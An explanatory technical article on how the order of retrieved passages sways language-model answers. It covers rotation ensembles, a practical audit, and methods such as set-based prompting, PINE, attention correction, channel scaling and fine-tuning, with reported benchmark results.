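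If a share p of the possible orders leads to answer A and the rest lead to answer B, one shuffle gives A with probability p. Two people who ask the same question then get different answers with probability

2p(1 − p).

For p = 0.7, that is 42%. Fixing the order, for example by sorting passages by file number, would give both people the same answer, but that answer would be no better supported, because another numbering could have produced the other one.

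### Running several orders and comparing the answers

A system can detect this kind of instability by answering the same question with the passages in several orders. Five passages have 120 orders but only five rotations:

1 2 3 4 5, 2 3 4 5 1, 3 4 5 1 2, 4 5 1 2 3, 5 1 2 3 4.

Across these five rotations, each passage appears in each position exactly once, so no passage gains an overall advantage from its position. Suppose a prompt contains 250 tokens of instructions and five passages of 250 tokens each, for a total of 1,500 tokens. Five rotations then take 7,500 input tokens, while all 120 orders take 180,000. Ten passages have ten rotations but more than 3.6 million possible orders. The calls can run in parallel, so the user need not wait five times as long. However, reordering limits the savings from prompt caching, in which a provider reuses its work on the opening part of a repeated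 prompt.

Rotating the five passages puts each one in every position equally often, but it doesn't balance which passages are next to each other. Passage 2 comes directly after passage 1 in four of the five orders and never directly after passage 4. If neighbours matter, ten carefully chosen orders are enough for every passage to come directly after every other one equally often.

The simplest way to combine the answers is to take the most common one. This makes the result steadier, but it makes it more accurate only if most orders lead to the right answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the system picks five orders at random. If 70% of all orders lead to the right answer, the majority of the five is right 84% of the time. If only 40% do, it is right 32% of the time, which is worse than a single call. A similar method for ranking tasks, permutation self-consistency, combines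 the rankings from several input orders. Hutter and colleagues say it consistently improves rankings and reduces position bias.

The system can also decline to answer, or show both answers, when the orders disagree. Suppose it answers only if at least four of five random orders give the same answer. A question answered correctly under 95% of orders will pass 98% of the time, but an unstable question, with orders split evenly between two answers, will still pass 37.5% of the time. Requiring all five to agree cuts that to about 6%, but the system then declines the 95% question 23% of the time. Where sources conflict, a builder can add the score described earlier that estimates the risk of a confident error.

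A model can give the same answer in every order and still be wrong. If every passage repeats the same mistake, the model will probably give the same wrong answer in all 120 orders.

*Stable-RAG* avoids generating 120 answers by running each order only up to the point where the answer would begin. It groups the model's internal states at that point and generates one answer per group. The model must still read all 120 prompts, and the method needs access to the model's internals. The paper uses it to prepare training data, where that much computation is easier to justify than in a live service. In a live service, it makes sense to try several orders only for questions where a wrong answer would have serious consequences, or where the retrieved passages visibly contradict each other.

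### An audit for a working system

A team can find out how much order matters in its own system with about 200 real questions and a few thousand calls.

1. Save each question with the exact prompt the system sent, including the passages in their original order. Record the correct answer wherever someone can establish it.

2. Run every prompt five times unchanged, then once in each of five rotations (for longer lists, five rotations spread evenly through the list). In each set, count the questions for which any two answers differ in meaning. The unchanged runs give the noise floor, so subtract their count from the other one. Use the same number of runs in both sets.

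3. Compare accuracy with the passages in ranked, reversed and shuffled order. Look only at the questions that one order gets right and another gets wrong. If two orders differ on 20 questions, a split of 13 to 7 could easily be chance. A split of 15 to 5 or wider would occur only about 4% of the time if neither order were better.

4. Test the search separately. For questions with a known source, check whether the right passage reached the model at all, and whether the system misses more answers that stand late in a document. For questions that need several facts, check that all of them arrived.

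5. Read the unstable cases. A contradiction between two undated pages calls for dates, a list full of near-copies calls for a filter, and a convincing passage about the wrong person calls for a better reranker.

6. Repeat the audit after any change to the model, the prompt template or the search method, since each of them can change which position has the advantage.

If rotating the order changes barely more answers than rerunning with the order unchanged, the team can leave the order alone and focus on the search.

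## Can a model be made indifferent to order?

Two methods change how a model processes a prompt so that every order of the passages is mathematically guaranteed to give the same output. Other methods correct the model's attention or train it further, which reduces the effect of order without removing it. All of these methods need access to the model's internals, so users of a closed model can't apply them. The language models in the experiments below date from 2024 or earlier.

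### Processing the passages in parallel

A transformer gets the order of passages from its causal mask and position numbers. McIlroy-Young, Olson and colleagues (2024), in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning*, changed both for a chosen set of passages. Their method, called set-based prompting, changes the model's computation but not the wording of the prompt.

Suppose a prompt has ten tokens of instructions, then passages A, B and C with three, two and four tokens, then a question. An ordinary model numbers the passage tokens from 11 to 19. Set-based prompting starts every passage at 11, so A runs from 11 to 13, B from 11 to 12 and C from 11 to 14. The question starts at 15, after the longest passage. The mask lets a token in A attend to the instructions and to earlier tokens in A, but not to B or C.

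A's vectors are therefore the same wherever A stands in the prompt. The question's tokens then attend to all three passages. For each passage, let Z be the sum of the exponentials of its tokens' scores, and let S be the sum of their value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential. Leaving out the instructions and the question, which don't move, the output for a question token is

(S_A + S_B + S_C) / (Z_A + Z_B + Z_C).

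Putting passage C first changes only the order of the additions. The same holds in every layer, so the answer can't depend on the order of the passages, apart from tiny rounding differences on real hardware. The guarantee fails if the passages have labels such as "Document 1", because the order is then part of the text.

Set-based prompting may reduce accuracy because it prevents the model from using one passage to interpret another. Suppose passage A reports that a firm opened a plant in Leeds, and passage B adds that "the company closed it in 2024". An ordinary model that has already processed A can link "the company" and "it" to A while it processes B. With set-based prompting, the model can make that link only when it reaches the question. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that accuracy might also drop because the model does less computation and was never trained on inputs in which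 several tokens share a position number.

They tested GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on multiple-choice questions, treating the answer options as the set. On 9,741 common-sense questions, every model except Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored within the range set by two ordinary orders. This range runs from the share of questions answered correctly in both orders to the share answered correctly in at least one, so it is wide for a model whose answers often change with the order. A second test used exam questions and all 24 orders of four options. The Llama 2 models did about as well as in a typical order or better, but Llama 3, though no longer affected by order, did as badly as it had in its worst one.

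In a retrieval test with ten documents, researchers got the best results by splitting the documents into a few groups and processing the groups in parallel, keeping the usual order and attention inside each group. The model is then guaranteed to be indifferent only to the order of the groups, so its output can still depend on the order of documents within a group.

Set-based prompting needs slightly less computation than ordinary processing. A's vectors depend only on A and the instructions, so a system could also compute them once and reuse them for other questions.

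### Attention in both directions

In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) kept the attention between passages but made it run both ways. Each token can attend to every token in the other passages, but only to earlier tokens in its own, so word order within a passage still matters.

The passages still need position numbers, which the method, PINE, computes from their content. When the model processes passage A, it scores the relevance of B and C by how strongly A's tokens attend to theirs, leaving out the position encoding. It then numbers the passages as if A came last, with the more relevant passage just before it. If B scores higher than C, the order is C, B, A. The model might use the order C, A, B when it processes B, and B, C, A when it processes the question.

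None of these orders comes from the prompt. The vectors entering the first layer represent only the words, so they don't depend on the prompt's order. If the vectors entering a layer don't depend on that order, neither do the scores, the computed orders or the vectors leaving the layer. The prompt's order therefore doesn't affect any layer or the answer.

Wang and colleagues had models choose the better of two answers in RewardBench, a benchmark that covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives accuracy on the reasoning part for the seven tested models with at least 7 billion parameters. The averages are calculated from the two columns before them.

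| Model | Better answer first | Better answer second | Average of the two | Shuffled, as published | PINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 80.3% | 66.0% | 73.2% | 65.3% | 73.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 87.8% | 80.3% | 84.1% | 78.9% | 87.6% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 62.1% | 54.3% | 58.2% | 59.3% | 63.0% |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.3% | 73.6% | 76.0% | 66.8% | 76.7% |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 83.0% | 68.7% | 75.9% | 68.2% | 69.0% |
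| Qwen1.5-110B | 90.0% | 73.0% | 81.5% | 78.0% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 76.0% | 84.9% | 85.5% | 91.3% |

PINE was more accurate than the worse of the two orders for every model, by 0.3 to 15.3 points. The paper's main result is a gain of 8 to 10 points in most cases over a shuffled order, but that baseline looks too low. Shuffling puts each pair in one order or the other, so its accuracy should be close to the average of the two. For four of the models, it is lower than the accuracy in either order, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Compared with the average of the two orders, PINE's effect ranges from a loss of about 7 points to a gain of about 6. On the full benchmark, the same comparison gives between −2.8 and +1.5 points for these models.

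The results also show that a judge does worse when it can't compare the answers directly. Two earlier methods block attention between the answers and give them the same position numbers, much as set-based prompting does. With Llama-3-8B, they scored 55.4% and 56.5% on the reasoning part, at least 17 points below PINE.

On question answering with Llama-3-70B, averaged over positions, PINE scored 1.2 points higher than ordinary processing with 10 documents and 2.0 points lower with 20. The researchers suspect that the relevance scores become less reliable as the list grows.

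With unoptimized code, PINE took about twice as long as ordinary processing for pairs of answers and about eight times as long for 20 documents. Running a pair in both orders takes roughly as long as PINE and needs no access to the model's internals. On the full benchmark, combining the two orders scored 65.9% with Llama-3-8B and 61.3% with Qwen1.5-7B, compared with 66.7% and 61.5% for PINE. PINE's advantage was larger on the reasoning part, at 4 to 5 points.

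### Subtracting the effect of position

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Found in the Middle*, tried to correct attention while the model runs. They assume that the attention a document receives at position k is the sum of two parts:

attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k).

The method estimates the bias by placing the same dummy document at each position in turn and recording the attention it receives. Subtracting this from a real document's attention at the same position leaves the document's relevance, plus a constant that is the same for every document. Suppose a distractor in first place receives 0.050 and the gold document in tenth place receives 0.030, while the dummy receives 0.045 and 0.010 in those positions. The corrected scores are 0.005 for the distractor and 0.020 for the gold document, so the gold document now ranks higher. The method then rescales the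 attention in the upper half of the model's layers to follow the corrected scores.

The sum is a simplification, but it has some support. When the gold document was in the middle of 20 documents, Vicuna-7B's raw attention ranked it in the top three in 21% of cases, compared with 68% for the corrected attention. The model had often picked up the document's relevance, but the effect of position obscured this in the raw attention.

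The next table shows accuracy with 20 documents before and after the correction, for two 7-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia questions and on invented biographies.

| Model and questions | Gold document 1st | Gold document 10th | Gold document 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, Wikipedia | 71.9% → 66.4% | 47.3% → 56.2% | 50.7% → 51.8% |
| Tulu, Wikipedia | 56.9% → 57.2% | 35.3% → 43.1% | 46.6% → 61.5% |
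| Vicuna, biographies | 53.7% → 57.8% | 43.6% → 51.2% | 60.2% → 68.8% |
| Tulu, biographies | 80.4% → 82.2% | 60.3% → 75.2% | 95.8% → 96.1% |

The correction raised accuracy at the worst position by 4 to 15 points, and the main loss was 5.5 points for Vicuna when the gold document came first. Accuracy still varied with position. On the biographies, the gap between Vicuna's best and worst positions grew slightly, because accuracy rose at every position. Attention sorting, which reorders the documents without changing the model, had higher average accuracy than the correction in five of the eight comparisons Hsieh and colleagues made with 10 and 20 documents.

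Measuring the bias takes an extra run of the model for each position, so 20 documents need about 20 extra runs. Two corrections from 2026 avoid these extra runs. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* estimates the bias from the prompt itself, but its correction helped only one of the two models tested. Schuhmacher and colleagues adapted the idea to embedding models by dividing a text into blocks of 128 tokens and giving every block the same total attention. That suits an embedding, which should represent the whole text, but a model answering a question should give the relevant passage more attention than the rest.

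### Scaling one channel

A language model represents each token as a vector with thousands of entries, called channels. In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for channels whose values rise or fall steadily from the start of a text to its end, whatever the words are. They averaged the vectors over 2,000 random strings and kept the ten channels with the smoothest trend. They then tried multiplying each channel's values by different amounts on 100 retrieval examples, and chose the channel and multiplier that gave the lowest error.

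In Mistral-7B, the search selected channel 213 and a multiplier of zero, which sets the channel to zero. In two Llama 2 models, the multiplier was −1, which reverses the channel's sign. The change applies only to the attention of the prompt's last token in the middle layers, because wider changes made the output unstable.

The table shows five models' accuracy before and after scaling on two tests. The first is the 20-document test with the gold document in tenth place. The second is finding a random identifier in a list of 140 pairs, with accuracy taken at the worst of five positions.

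| Model | 10th of 20 documents | Worst position, 140 identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 40.4% → 45.0% | 39.0% → 17.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 46.8% → 53.6% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 45.2% → 47.6% | 18.2% → 35.4% |
| Gemma-7B | 28.2% → 36.0% | 62.4% → 95.8% |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 52.2% → 53.6% | 56.4% → 76.6% |

Llama-2-13B did much worse on the identifiers, where its average over all five positions fell from 71.0% to 53.9%. The identifier results also somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the researchers had chosen the channels on the same kind of task.

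Scaling barely changed Vicuna-7B's and Mistral-7B's scores on a general exam, so it didn't noticeably damage their other abilities. With Llama-2-7B, it increased the time for 500 document questions from 14 minutes to 15, and the time for the longer identifier lists from 22 minutes to 32. But Yu and colleagues acknowledge that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are nearly perfect on retrieval tests of this kind, so scaling may have little left to improve.

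### Training the model to ignore position

Training takes more work at the start but needs no extra computation for each question. The simplest approach is to train on questions whose relevant documents appear in many different positions. Yu and colleagues put *Never Lost in the Middle* (2023) in this group. Hsieh and colleagues object that such training requires a large investment in data.

*Position Bias Mitigates Position Bias* (2025) uses the answers a model gives when the gold document is in a favoured position to train it to do better when the document is elsewhere. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs. After training, Llama-3-8B averaged 56.7% over 20 positions on one set of questions, close to the 57.9% it reached with the gold document in the best position. An average over 20 positions can still include one or two where the model does badly.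 Mistral-7B, trained with 20 documents, remained accurate when given up to 50, with similar results across positions.

Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, trained two versions of Llama-2-7B to work with set-based prompting. They used about 12,000 exam questions and a loss that compares the correct option with the strongest wrong one:

loss = max(0, 1 − (p − n)).

Here p is the average log-probability per token of the correct option, and n is the highest such value among the wrong options. If p is −1.2 and n is −1.5, the correct option leads by 0.3 and the loss is 0.7. Training widens the lead until it reaches 1. Training with the usual loss, which only raises the probability of the correct option, lowered accuracy.

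After this training, the models answered more questions correctly with set-based prompting than the original models did with ordinary prompts, even counting a question as correct if the original models got it right in either of two orders. This was also true on two sets of questions the models had not trained on. Some of the gain may come from general practice with multiple-choice questions, but training on ordinary prompts helped less, so practice with the new format also mattered.

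Order-independent processing, however, made summaries clearly worse, and the training didn't fix them. Brown and McIlroy took 20-sentence excerpts from company reports, split each into four groups of five sentences, and processed the groups in parallel. In the published example, an ordinary summary of an aviation company's report covered its business, its sales growth and the pandemic. The original model's order-independent summary drew only on the last group of sentences. Because the method ignores the order of the groups, the summary would leave out the same three groups in any arrangement.

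### Would these methods help with conflicting evidence?

None of these experiments tested models on sources that disagree or on moral or political judgments. RewardBench comes closest, because choosing the better of two answers involves preferences, and part of the benchmark concerns safety. But the largest gains on RewardBench were in reasoning, where usually only one of the two answers is correct.

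On Han and colleagues' health questions, six models given conflicting pages were right in both orders on about 68% of the page pairs, wrong in both on about 14%, and changed their answer on about 19%. An invariant method would remove all the changes. If it left the stable answers alone, accuracy would be between 68% and 86%, depending on which page it favoured in the unstable cases. Invariance alone doesn't determine which page that is. PINE would place the page it scores as more relevant closest to the question, but a highly relevant page can still be false.

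On a contested moral question, a model indifferent to order would give the same verdict whichever of two arguments came first, but it might base that verdict on the arguments' wording or a bias from its training. Removing the advantage of being listed first is still worthwhile when a model compares job applicants, because neither applicant should gain from it.

### Does longer reasoning make these methods unnecessary?

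For factual questions, Li and colleagues see a simpler remedy in having the model reason before it answers, which they call a "costly but general approach" to position bias. Frontier models' performance usually varies little with position anyway, so a developer with access to one has little reason to alter its attention just to find one fact among 20 documents.

Li and colleagues acknowledge, however, that long reasoning may be impractical for real-time applications and that remedies needing less computation remain attractive when computation is limited. A model processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel but writes its reasoning one token at a time, so a thousand tokens of reasoning delay an answer far more than a thousand extra tokens of prompt. A company that sorts millions of short messages with a small model might prefer to train it once, or to scale a channel for a few per cent more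 running time. This argument is much weaker for PINE, because its eightfold slowdown could delay an answer as much as a short chain of reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore order either. The Llama model in *A, B, C, or Stable?* still changed about half of its answers with reasoning enabled. If a model is order-invariant by construction, order can't change its answers, so any remaining changes are noise.
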